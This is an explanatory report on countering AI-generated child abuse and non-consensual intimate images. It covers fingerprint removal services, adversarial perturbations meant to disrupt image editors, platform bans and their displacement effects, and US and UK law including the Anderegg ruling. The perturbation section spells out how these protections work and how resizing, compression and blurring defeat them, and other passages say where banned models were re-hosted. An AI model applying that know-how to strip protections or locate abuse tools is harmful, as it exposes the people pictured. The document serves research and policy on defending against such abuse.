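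Client-side scanning also works poorly against people who make CSAM with local models. They already avoid hosted services because they fear leaving records, and they can generate pictures on a computer that has no scanning software. Mandatory scanning on every phone would mostly examine the pictures of people who have nothing to do with CSAM.

### Reporting and removal services

A victim can use fingerprints without anyone scanning private devices. StopNCII lets adults create a fingerprint of an intimate picture on their own phone or computer. The picture stays on the device, and the service sends the fingerprint to participating companies, which can block matching uploads. At Report Remove, the service for British children, IWF analysts look at each picture before adding its fingerprint to a list.

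These services can handle AI-generated pictures as well as photographs, because software computes the fingerprint the same way for both. They also work regardless of which model made a picture or whether someone made it at home.

The main limit of these services is timing, because victims have to know about a picture, and usually need a copy of it, before they can use them. The services can therefore help most when someone threatens to publish a picture that the victim has already seen. Report Remove received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. These reports include real photographs, so the figures don't measure the use of AI, but they show that many children now use the service while blocking the picture may still prevent its spread.

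Participation is voluntary or limited to certain companies, and abusive forums have no reason to join. Matching can also fail when someone crops or edits the picture heavily. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found high miss rates on celebrity photographs, so companies probably shouldn't rely on one kind of fingerprint.

Lawful users lose little by comparison. A false match may remove an innocent post, but the company can check the post and restore it. When nobody at the service sees the picture, a politician, for example, could misuse the service by submitting an embarrassing but lawful photograph to suppress it. A company can reduce this risk by having staff look at the first matching upload before blocking the rest.

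### Altering photographs before posting them

Some tools try to prevent abusive pictures from being made by adding a faint pattern to the original photograph. People barely notice the pattern, but it disrupts an AI editor. Researchers call this immunising the photograph, though it has little in common with immunising a model against fine-tuning.

Most editors first run a photograph through an encoder, which compresses it into a smaller table of numbers, and make their changes there. Let x be the photograph, d the change to it and E the encoder. A protection tool looks for a d that makes this distance as small as possible:

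distance between E(x + d) and a chosen target

while keeping every value in d between −e and e

The limit e keeps the change faint. Colour values in an ordinary digital picture run from 0 to 255, and if e is 4, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The target might be the encoder's output for a plain grey picture. If the method worked perfectly, people would still see a woman on a beach while the editing model worked from a grey rectangle.

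The tool finds d in small steps:

1. It runs the altered photograph through the encoder and measures the distance to the target.
2. It calculates, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the distance.
3. It moves each value slightly in that direction, without going beyond e.
4. It repeats the process, typically a few hundred times.

Each change is tiny, but a photograph has millions of pixels and the tool coordinates them all to push the encoder the same way.

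PhotoGuard introduced this approach against diffusion editors in 2023. Two other tools came out that year, Anti-DreamBooth to stop people from fine-tuning a model on someone's face and Glaze to protect artists' styles. Newer tools often work without a target. *SPIN* (2026), for example, searches for a faint change that makes the edited picture as different as possible from what the editor would otherwise produce.

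### Tests against current editors

Editing models rarely work on a photograph at full size. Phones take pictures of ten megapixels or more, and current models shrink them to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. If a model reduces the width and height by a factor of eight, each new pixel blends 64 old ones, so a protective pattern that raises one pixel's value and lowers its neighbour's mostly cancels out. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that a pattern resembling random noise keeps only 1/s² of its energy when the width and height shrink by a factor of s. That leaves a quarter of the energy at s = 2 and 1.6% at s = 8.

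They tested this on 160 photographs with current open-weight editors, including three FLUX.2 models. They gave each editor a protected and an unprotected copy of each photograph, with the same instruction and the same starting noise, and measured how different the two results looked. A score of 0 means the protection had no visible effect on the edit, and higher scores mean more disruption. The table shows results for the smallest FLUX.2 editor, with e = 4.

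| Protection | Photograph shrunk by 2 | Photograph shrunk by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, made for one size | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| PhotoGuard, averaged over sizes | 0.281 | 0.171 |
| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.323 | 0.192 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.466 |

Mist is another older tool, and SRIM is the new method from Guo and colleagues. At each step, SRIM picks one of several image sizes, usually the one where the protection is weakest, and strengthens the protection at that size. At the smallest size, edits of photographs with the older protections stayed close to edits of unprotected ones, while SRIM still disrupted the edits.

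Compression weakened every method. In a smaller test on 40 photographs, SRIM's lowest score across the sizes was 0.398. Saving the reduced picture as a JPEG at a common quality setting lowered that score to 0.150 and PhotoGuard's from 0.144 to 0.095. Slight blurring lowered SRIM's score to 0.284. Websites routinely shrink and compress the photographs people upload, so much of the protection can be lost before anyone tries to remove it.

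A stronger protection also has drawbacks for the person who uses it. SRIM took almost three minutes per photograph on a professional graphics card, so most people would need a company to process their photographs, which means uploading private pictures to another server. At a normal viewing size, SRIM's pattern was also more noticeable than PhotoGuard's. When Guo and colleagues adjusted the methods to be equally visible, SRIM still disrupted edits about twice as much as the best older method.

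The scores are also weak evidence of protection against nudification. Guo and colleagues asked the editors to add snow or turn a photograph into a watercolour. A high score means that the result changed, but a distorted nude picture of a recognisable woman could still humiliate her.

### Protection against an unknown model

A protection tool has to choose an encoder before the photograph goes online, and so before anyone knows which editor an abuser will use. Guo and colleagues used the FLUX.2 encoder to protect photographs from FLUX.2 editors, which all share it. This is reasonable for a popular family of models, but it doesn't show that the same photograph would resist Qwen-Image or Wan. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six earlier protections on 2,100 editing tasks and found that they largely failed once a different kind of model had processed the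 picture.

Some designers report better results. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a protection against fine-tuning on someone's photographs. In its designers' tests, it withstood blurring, compression and resizing. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) presents one pattern that works on many photographs, so a phone wouldn't need to calculate a new one for each. A pattern made for one editing model also worked against others, but the models tested were older: InstructPix2Pix and two versions of Stable Diffusion.

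Different ways of scoring explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a protection still spoils an edit after six kinds of image processing but fails after a seventh. Its average score is high, but an abuser who tries all seven can still make the edit. *BlurGuard* (2025) therefore takes the lowest score for each photograph after seven kinds of processing. This test is severe if the abuser is a casual user who tries once and gives up, but fair if the abuser uses a paid nudification service, whose operator can build in the processing once for every customer.

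Even a perfect tool would protect only the photographs someone ran through it, and friends, schools and employers post pictures too. Restricting who can see an account helps against strangers, but Molly Kelley's family photographs reached someone she knew. Altering new photographs may prevent some casual attempts to misuse them, but people who rely on this protection may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

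## What happened when developers and hosts changed the rules

Laboratory tests can show that a protection makes abusive pictures harder to produce, but not whether people then give up or go elsewhere. Natural experiments provide some evidence. A company changes its rules for its own reasons, and researchers compare what people do with and without the change. Other things usually change at the same time, which weakens the comparison.

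### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, released between August and October 2022, on weakly filtered pictures from the web. For version 2.0, released that November, it filtered adult pictures out of the training data. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details about sexual content in the training data.

Kamachee and colleagues compared how much sexual material on Civitai was labelled with each version. They added up the results of searches for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". They also compared the number of fine-tuned models with sexual tags to the number of ordinary ones. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

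| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the three searches | over 179,345 | 128 | over 300,000 |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary models (implied) | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |

Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search, so the true totals for version 1 and SDXL are higher. A picture that matches two of the search words may also count twice. Neither problem affects the comparison much, because the count for version 2 is only 128.

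The search results suggest that the filter cut sexual use by more than 99.9%, but people built very little of any kind on version 2. Version 1 had 199 times as many sexual models, and also about 81 times as many ordinary ones. If version 2 had simply been unpopular, with the same mix of models as version 1, it would have had about 456 sexual models:

930 × 0.49 ≈ 456

It had 186, about 60% fewer. That is a better estimate of the fall specific to sexual content, although it would be too low if the filter also caused the general unpopularity.

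Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit post that said people had "abandoned" version 2 of Stable Diffusion because it couldn't generate sexual content. Another user called it "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", which points to other causes as well. Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, which processes the prompt, and many artists' names no longer had the effect users expected. This gave people who wanted pictures in a particular painter's style a reason to stay with version 1, whether or not they wanted nudity. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that architectural changes and community preferences may have contributed.

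Sexual content returned with SDXL, but this isn't strong evidence of the filter's effect because Stability AI didn't say that it had dropped the filter. Kamachee and colleagues write only that the company "appears to have reverted" to training on sexual material. If they inferred this partly from the rise in sexual use, the same rise can't also show what dropping a filter does. SDXL was also a larger and better model, which would have attracted users of every kind.

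Stable Diffusion 2 seems to have lost a smaller share of its ability to make sexual pictures than of its users. In the PATRONUS tests, version 2.1 produced an unsafe picture for 32% of sexual prompts, compared with 40% for version 1.4. Stability AI had loosened the filter for version 2.1, so version 2.0 might have produced fewer. Even so, many users may have left because version 1 was available and slightly more convenient, not because version 2 made sexual pictures impossible.

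People who wanted sexual pictures could keep using Stable Diffusion version 1, which was already on their computers. The figures show that people largely avoided the filtered version 2.0, but not that anyone stopped making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). At best, the filter delayed better tools by the eight months between version 2.0 and SDXL.

Filtering may also have made ordinary pictures of people worse. Users complained that version 2.0 drew human bodies badly, and many made the same complaint in June 2024 about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which often gave people who were lying down tangled or missing limbs. They blamed the removal of nudes from the training data. This is plausible, since a model may learn anatomy partly from pictures of unclothed people, and a strict filter can also discard swimwear and classical paintings. But the users had no unfiltered copy of either model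 to compare, so they were guessing. The controlled experiments by Creţu and colleagues are better evidence that filtering has side effects, although they filtered out images of children, not nudity.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 because card payment processors pressured it. In April, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

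These concessions weren't enough for Civitai to keep its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site paused card payments from 23 May, so users could no longer buy its internal currency or start memberships. In the same month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether, citing new laws in the United States and Europe as another reason, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

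A second model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models and called the move temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes payment companies as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online.

Payment companies can influence a site that ignores its critics, because the site needs them to earn money. But they don't have to distinguish abuse from lawful material, and these restrictions often didn't. Civitai's April rules covered drawings of invented adults, and Tensor.Art's covered pornography in general. Private companies settled this between themselves, and people who made lawful erotica lost a place to publish it, with no obvious way to appeal. The ban on models of real people targeted the harm more directly, although it also removed models that people could have used for satire.

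### What became of the banned models

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models. Users had begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May. By July, volunteers had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, and hundreds of people in the Discord group were still looking for others.

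This is about a tenth of the deleted models, but misuse may have fallen by less than nine-tenths, since the volunteers may have saved the most popular models first. The count also leaves out copies from the almost 15 million earlier downloads that Hawkins and colleagues recorded, which people can still share privately, as Wagner and Cetinić note.

The copies on Hugging Face were harder to find than the originals. Uploaders gave them generic names, so searching for an actress would not bring up the model of her. People had to know about a separate website that listed the contents. This may have put off some casual users, but it also made the models harder for Hugging Face's moderators to notice.

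A 404 Media reporter identified the copies with help from Wagner and Cetinić, who had kept a list of the deleted models and each file's cryptographic hash. Hugging Face could in principle have used such a list to block exact copies automatically.

Wang and colleagues found an even faster reaction to the earlier rule change. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, many models appeared on an archive site with no published content policy. The timing is good evidence that the new rules caused the move, since it is hard to think of another reason for it to happen that day.

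By the end of May 2026, about 12% of the models in Wang and colleagues' collection, or roughly 2,900, had lost their original page to a ban but were still available through the archive. The collection could include only models that were still online somewhere, so this figure doesn't show what share of banned models survived. The researchers would have found the same 2,900 whether the sites had banned 3,000 models in total or 50,000.

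The same collection gives a rough count of the models of real people still publicly available a year after the ban. Wang and colleagues found 935 across eight sites, while Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. The number certainly fell, given how many models Civitai deleted, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the two studies searched in different ways.

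Wang and colleagues' keyword search found only 621 prohibited models of any kind on Hugging Face, although 404 Media had found more than 5,000 models of real people there the previous summer. Hugging Face may have deleted many of them, or the search may have missed them because their names were generic.

Civitai remained the largest source in the collection, with 10,678 of the 23,947 models. It had stopped hosting models of real people but still hosted sexual models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it had 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024. There is no comparable figure from late 2026, so the effect of the new rules on its traffic is unknown.

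The ban also came as the method it targeted was becoming less important. Someone can make a fake nude of a colleague from one photograph, perhaps with a sexual LoRA that Civitai still permits, without needing a LoRA of her, so the ban probably helped actresses more than colleagues and classmates.

### Hugging Face's response to complaints

Hugging Face already had a rule that applied to many of the re-uploaded models, so its handling of them shows how well it enforced that rule. Its content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, though 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbids models of real people.

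In July 2025, journalists sent Hugging Face links to models intended for making sexual images of celebrities, including one that depicted an actress as a teenager and had been online for almost five months. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models and didn't ban the people who had uploaded the most. A spokeswoman said that staff were always working to identify such content and asked the public to report it. She didn't answer when asked whether the company also searched for it.

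When the journalists checked again in June 2026, most of the users they had identified still had accounts, although some or all of their content was gone, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Many similar LoRAs were still available, including more than a dozen from one user for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. Hugging Face evidently acted on some specific complaints, but that leaves journalists and victims to find abusive models.

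In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin audited the web apps that Hugging Face calls Spaces. Politicians reacted within days. Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. On 30 July, US senator Maggie Hassan sent the company's chief executive a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

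Hassan's letter cites Hugging Face's response, as reported by WIRED. The company had acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what had prevented such filtering or scanning, how many Spaces could generate non-consensual intimate images, how many the company had removed, and how a victim could report one. She set a deadline of 20 August.

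The company's technical objection has some merit. Other people write the code for the Spaces, and each app can handle prompts and pictures differently, so a single filter might not work for all of them. But Hugging Face could test the apps without monitoring every user. On 5 August, Bouchaud and Semenzin's organisation, AI Forensics, announced a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce NCII, and said it had found Spaces that could.

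Testing apps would also intrude less on users than scanning their requests, because the tester can supply its own artificial picture. An operator could still pass the test and change the app afterwards, so Hugging Face would need to repeat the test. Some apps that fail would also have lawful uses, and Hugging Face could ask their developers to add a filter before it removes them.

There is little public evidence of what Hugging Face changed between August and December. Its enforcement still looked uneven in a related area. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company had removed one language model marketed for cyberattacks while similar ones stayed up. That isn't evidence about image editing, and nobody appears to have repeated the July audit to see whether the Spaces improved.

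Such a test would be worth repeating because shutting down a Space, unlike deleting a model file, immediately cuts off its users. Users without a suitable computer, or the skill to run a model on it, then need another service.

### When a large deepfake site closed

The most careful study of displacement concerns a site where people shared sexual deepfakes and taught one another to make them. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The president had already indicated he would sign it. The site closed a week later because, its operators said, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service.

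Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened on three other websites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They counted new posts, new contributors and new requests in the sections for deepfakes. To estimate what would have happened anyway, they used a method called synthetic control. It combines the site's other pornographic sections into a weighted average that follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. The same average then serves as the forecast for the period afterwards:

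estimated effect = actual posts − weighted average of other sections

Suppose the deepfake section and the weighted average both had 100 posts a week before the event. Afterwards, the average rose to 110 and the deepfake section to 150. The estimated effect is 40 posts a week, because general growth on the site accounts for the other 10.

On all three websites, deepfake activity stayed at or above the forecast. Posts, requests and, in some cases, the number of new contributors rose, and the increases lasted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure together mainly moved activity to other sites, and they found no sign that the three websites were taking material down.

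The finding that activity didn't collapse is convincing, but the claim that the closure caused the increase is less certain. The method accounts for growth in pornography generally, but not for growth specific to AI, and video models were improving quickly in the same months. On one website, the rise in posts and contributors began before either event. Some users may have anticipated the changes, but better tools would explain the early rise just as well.

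On one of the sites, the researchers counted material tagged "AI-generated", "Celebrities" and "Fakes", categories that are also broader than NCII. An AI-generated picture may show an invented person, and a picture of a celebrity may be a real photograph that she agreed to publish. Some of the added material could therefore be lawful.

After Reddit closed its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members also moved elsewhere, to the site that would close in 2025, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. The ban removed the material from a mainstream website but helped a specialised one grow. Research on other online communities is more mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some studies in which bans reduced activity and abuse on the original platform, and others in which people carried on in less visible places.

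Closing a site for sharing pictures also leaves the tools for making them in place. Indicator counted the closure as progress but said nudification services were "as entrenched as ever". There seems to be no comparable study of what users did after a major nudification service closed. Such a study would be more informative about people who can't run a model themselves.

### How much moved and how much stopped

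To find out how much deepfake activity stopped, researchers would need to subtract the losses from the gains:

net change = increase elsewhere − activity lost on the closed site

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured increases on three websites but didn't follow the closed site's members, so the total number of posts could still have fallen. For example, if the closed site had 1,000 posts a week and the others gained 400 because of the closure, the total would have fallen by 600. However, the other sites could easily have absorbed everyone. Earlier research had counted 1,880 contributors on the closed site. One of the others had 12,151 in its deepfake section alone, so adding all 1,880 would have increased that number by about 15%.

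Many committed makers probably move elsewhere when a host imposes a ban. The people who archived Civitai's models acted within days, knew where to go and needed only one surviving copy of each file. A ban by one host does little more than delay them unless other hosts enforce the same ban.

Casual users are harder to track. They don't join archive projects, and someone who gives up after failing to find a model leaves nothing for researchers to count. Studies of places where people still share deepfakes therefore tend to overstate displacement. Counting every deleted model as prevented abuse has the opposite bias. Requests on X fell sharply after xAI restricted Grok, but nobody established how many of the people who stopped asking switched to another tool.

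None of these cases provides a reliable percentage. They support the narrower conclusion that hosts can make abusive models much less visible within weeks, while the most active users keep their access. The studies did not measure whether fewer people became victims. Researchers could measure this by surveying comparable groups with the same questions before and after a rule change, both where the rules changed and where they stayed the same.

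## What laws forbid and courts protect

A model-sharing site's ban applies only on that site, while a criminal law applies throughout a country, including in people's homes. Whether someone has broken the law at home depends on the country and on what they did. Mai and colleagues compare how the laws of England and Wales and of the United States treat five acts.

| Act | England and Wales | US federal law | US states |
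|---|---|---|---|
| Making the images | CSAM and NCII | CSAM | CSAM in most states, NCII in some |
| Possessing them | CSAM | some CSAM | some states |
| Sharing them | CSAM and NCII | CSAM and NCII | CSAM in most states, NCII under varying definitions |
| Supplying a tool for making them | CSAM and NCII | neither | some states |
| Supplying instructions | CSAM | neither | neither |

These laws agree much more about sharing than about making or possessing, the two acts most relevant to someone who uses a model alone at home.

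### Making and possessing images in England and Wales

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in England and Wales even if the child in it doesn't exist. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and "pseudo-photographs", a term that includes photorealistic AI images. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers less realistic pictures, such as cartoons and illustrations, and sets a different threshold for what the picture must show. Someone who makes and keeps either kind on an offline computer commits an offence even if nobody else sees it.

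The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. A man in London who makes a fake nude of a colleague commits a crime even if he never shows it to anyone. In the United States, he would break no federal law on non-consensual intimate images, though he might break a state law.

British law also has "no real counterpart" to the American constitutional right to keep obscene material at home, according to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). The US ruling it discusses is the most important so far on images made with a local model.

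### The charges against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported to NCMEC that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. In the same conversation, the user said he had made the images with Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components to it and produced hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children. The Independent reports that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many showing child sexual abuse.

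The Justice Department said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM" when it announced charges against Anderegg in 2024. Prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under sixteen, and possessing them. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the other three, and the government appealed.

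On 25 August 2026, three judges of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) wrote for the court that the Constitution protected Anderegg's possession of the images in his home. There had been no trial, so the judges had to assume that the allegations were true.

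### The precedents behind the ruling

The First Amendment protects most speech, including pictures, but not obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions. By the standards of the community, the work as a whole must appeal to a "prurient" (unhealthy sexual) interest. It must show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion, in which the court relies on four other Supreme Court cases:

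- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969): police found three reels of obscene film in a man's home. The Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in private. Georgia's wish to protect his mind from the films was not a good enough reason.
- *New York v. Ferber* (1982): the Supreme Court allowed states to ban the sale of CSAM even if it isn't obscene. A child suffers abuse in its production, the pictures are a lasting record of that abuse, and sales provide a motive for more.
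- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990): police found four sexual photographs of adolescents in a man's home. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on private possession because Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market, not to control the man's thoughts.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002): Congress had banned pictures that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck this down because no child had suffered in making them, so the reasons in *Ferber* and *Osborne* didn't apply.

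Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which covers obscene depictions of minors even if the minors don't exist. Prosecutors used this law, now section 1466A of the federal criminal code, against Anderegg. The new ruling in his case affects the law on possession at home in the Seventh Circuit.

| | The image shows an actual child | The image shows no actual child |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | The government can punish possession (*Osborne*) | The Constitution protects possession at home (*Anderegg*) |
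| Not obscene | The government can punish possession (*Osborne*) | The Constitution protects the image itself (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

### Why the government's arguments failed

The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet, so the case involved interstate commerce and not just his home. The court replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material about adults. The court disagreed because *Stanley* had depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed.

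The government could still have won by showing a compelling reason to override the right, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. The government offered four reasons, but the Supreme Court had already rejected them all in *Free Speech Coalition*.

| The government's argument | The Supreme Court's answer in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Offenders can use the images to groom children | The government can't ban material for adults because it might reach children |
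| The images make abuse seem normal and encourage it | The connection between the images and actual abuse is too remote |
| A ban would shrink the market for real CSAM | If synthetic images were as good, few people would risk prosecution by abusing a child |
| Investigators can't easily tell synthetic images from real ones | The government can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

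The Supreme Court had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had only repeated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of people convicted of possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But a 2012 report by the commission concluded that most research didn't show that viewing CSAM causes people with no other risk factors to commit sex offences. A future court could therefore decide differently if researchers established a causal link.

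Technology has changed the argument about identification the most. In 2002, photorealistic fakes were mainly a prediction. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with that year's result but warned that if prosecutors could no longer prove that pictures showed real children, the government might have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images too. Lee quoted this warning in a separate opinion and wrote that prosecutors may now have reached that point. Judge Joshua Kolar joined the opinion. Both judges had misgivings about the Supreme Court precedents they had to follow, and they asked the Court for guidance.

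### What the ruling doesn't protect

The charges of production, distribution and transfer remain. *Stanley* protects only possession, and the Supreme Court has since allowed the government to ban selling obscene material, moving it between states and importing it, even for private use. The government's appeal concerned only the possession charge, so the Seventh Circuit had no reason to rule on the other charges.

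The distinction between possession and production matters for local models because anyone who generates a picture at home also produces it. According to The Independent, Anderegg claimed a right to produce obscene material at home as well as to possess it. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether private production has any protection. If it has none, prosecutors can charge people who generate such images with production, so the ruling is of limited use to them. The ruling may help most when prosecutors find images but can't prove how the person got them.

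*Anderegg* doesn't protect sexual images of real children either. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court set aside the question of "morphing", or altering innocent pictures of real children to look sexual, but observed that such pictures affect real children's interests. A boy who uses nudification software on a classmate's photograph therefore can't rely on *Anderegg*. A state that bans making nonconsensual intimate images of adults could similarly argue that it is protecting the person pictured, not the viewer's mind.

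Courts outside the Seventh Circuit don't have to follow the decision. A federal court in Ohio rejected Cody Prater's First Amendment challenge to charges under the same statute. According to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*, a jury then convicted him of receiving and possessing both CSAM and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Unlike Anderegg's appeal, his case also involved receiving the images.

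The statute can also apply to pictures that nobody would mistake for photographs. In March, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court in *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America* to review their client's conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. They say the cartoon depicted no real or realistic-looking person.

The government doesn't appear to have sought a rehearing in *Anderegg* or petitioned the Supreme Court. The normal 90-day deadline to petition passed on 23 November, but the Court can extend it by up to 60 days.

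### Whether synthetic images have real victims

Critics of the ruling object mainly to the assumption that synthetic images involve no real child. In *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, Jankowicz (2026) notes that Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 suspected instances of CSAM in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Jankowicz, who has been a target of sexual deepfakes, argues that real children were therefore "used" to make Anderegg's images, unlike the computer-generated pictures the Supreme Court considered in 2002. PACT, a child-protection group, makes a similar point in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* and calls the 2002 decision "dial-up-era jurisprudence".

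This argument is strong for a LoRA trained on pictures of abuse, because the LoRA's speciality comes from the child's abuse. It is weaker for a general model, which can combine concepts learned from pictures of children and from adult sexual content even if its training data contained no CSAM. Abuse pictures in the training data also contributed, however slightly, to the weights that draw landscapes, and nobody thinks that a landscape from Stable Diffusion is evidence of abuse. The argument would not apply at all to a model trained on data without CSAM.

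Lee raised a version of the argument that fits the precedents better. If people want real CSAM to train models, demand for synthetic images may increase demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. The judges had no evidence on this, so Lee left it as a possibility. The IWF found specialised models on a dark-web forum, some of which reproduced known victims. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish that offenders abuse more children to obtain training pictures.

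Jankowicz also discusses a lawsuit in which a survivor, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that xAI's Grok is generating new images of her childhood abuse. Her case is legally different because the images show an identifiable person, so *Anderegg* wouldn't protect someone who kept them at home.

Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, want the Supreme Court to revisit the subject. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the current scale of AI-generated CSAM at least warrants reconsidering the reasons behind *Free Speech Coalition*. Calvert (2026) says in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Court needs to clarify the law.

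The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Seventh Circuit Update Part 1* (2026) called the ruling a "big defense win". The fullest defence of the result, found in the precedents, is that if a state could punish someone for keeping a fictional picture because it might encourage a crime, it could punish someone for keeping a novel or a private drawing for the same reason. Seaton's case suggests this worry isn't far-fetched. But people who accept it can still support punishing those who send such pictures to a child, as Anderegg allegedly did, and the ruling still allows prosecutors to bring those cases.

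### Sharing and removal

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime in the United States to publish nonconsensual intimate images (NCII), including AI-generated ones. The Act covers images of children only if the child is identifiable. Platforms must act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform requirements.

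The Act can help a victim whether someone made the picture on a gaming computer or on a website. But the duty to find identical copies, like a fingerprint list, doesn't cover a new picture that someone generates from the same photograph. The Act also does nothing about a picture that stays on its maker's computer.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 puts broader duties on search engines and on services where users share content. They have to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering CSAM and NCII. Ofcom, the regulator, also treats links to such images as covered, so a site can't avoid its duties by hosting only links.

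### Laws against tools

Lawmakers have also begun to ban the software itself, so they must distinguish abuse tools from general image editors. They could judge a tool by its maker's intent, its capabilities or what it does for its users.

In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans making, possessing and distributing a "CSA image generator", meaning a program or service made in order to create CSAM. The definition depends on intent, so a program that could create CSAM but has another purpose doesn't qualify. The Act also created an offence covering generators of NCII of adults, under section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

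Texas applies a narrower version of the intent test in its Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025, which prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or NCII. A developer who could show a second, genuine purpose would have a defence. Tennessee's HB 0769 instead covers tools designed to create CSAM and, like the English law, includes knowing possession. A person could therefore break the law in Tennessee or England by knowingly keeping such a tool on a home computer, even without using it.

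Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, whatever the service's main purpose. According to Mai and colleagues, the law exempts services that work only if the user applies substantial technical or artistic skill to the result.

None of these laws makes a model's capability alone a crime. An open-weight editor that changes any photograph according to a written instruction shows why lawmakers may have avoided this, as does a LoRA that depicts a named actress and works with a general image model.

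| Test | General-purpose editor | LoRA of a named actress |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Lawful, unless evidence shows that its maker built it for abuse | Depends on how its maker described and advertised it |
| Capability | Banned if it can undress someone in a photograph | Banned if the test includes what it can do with other files |
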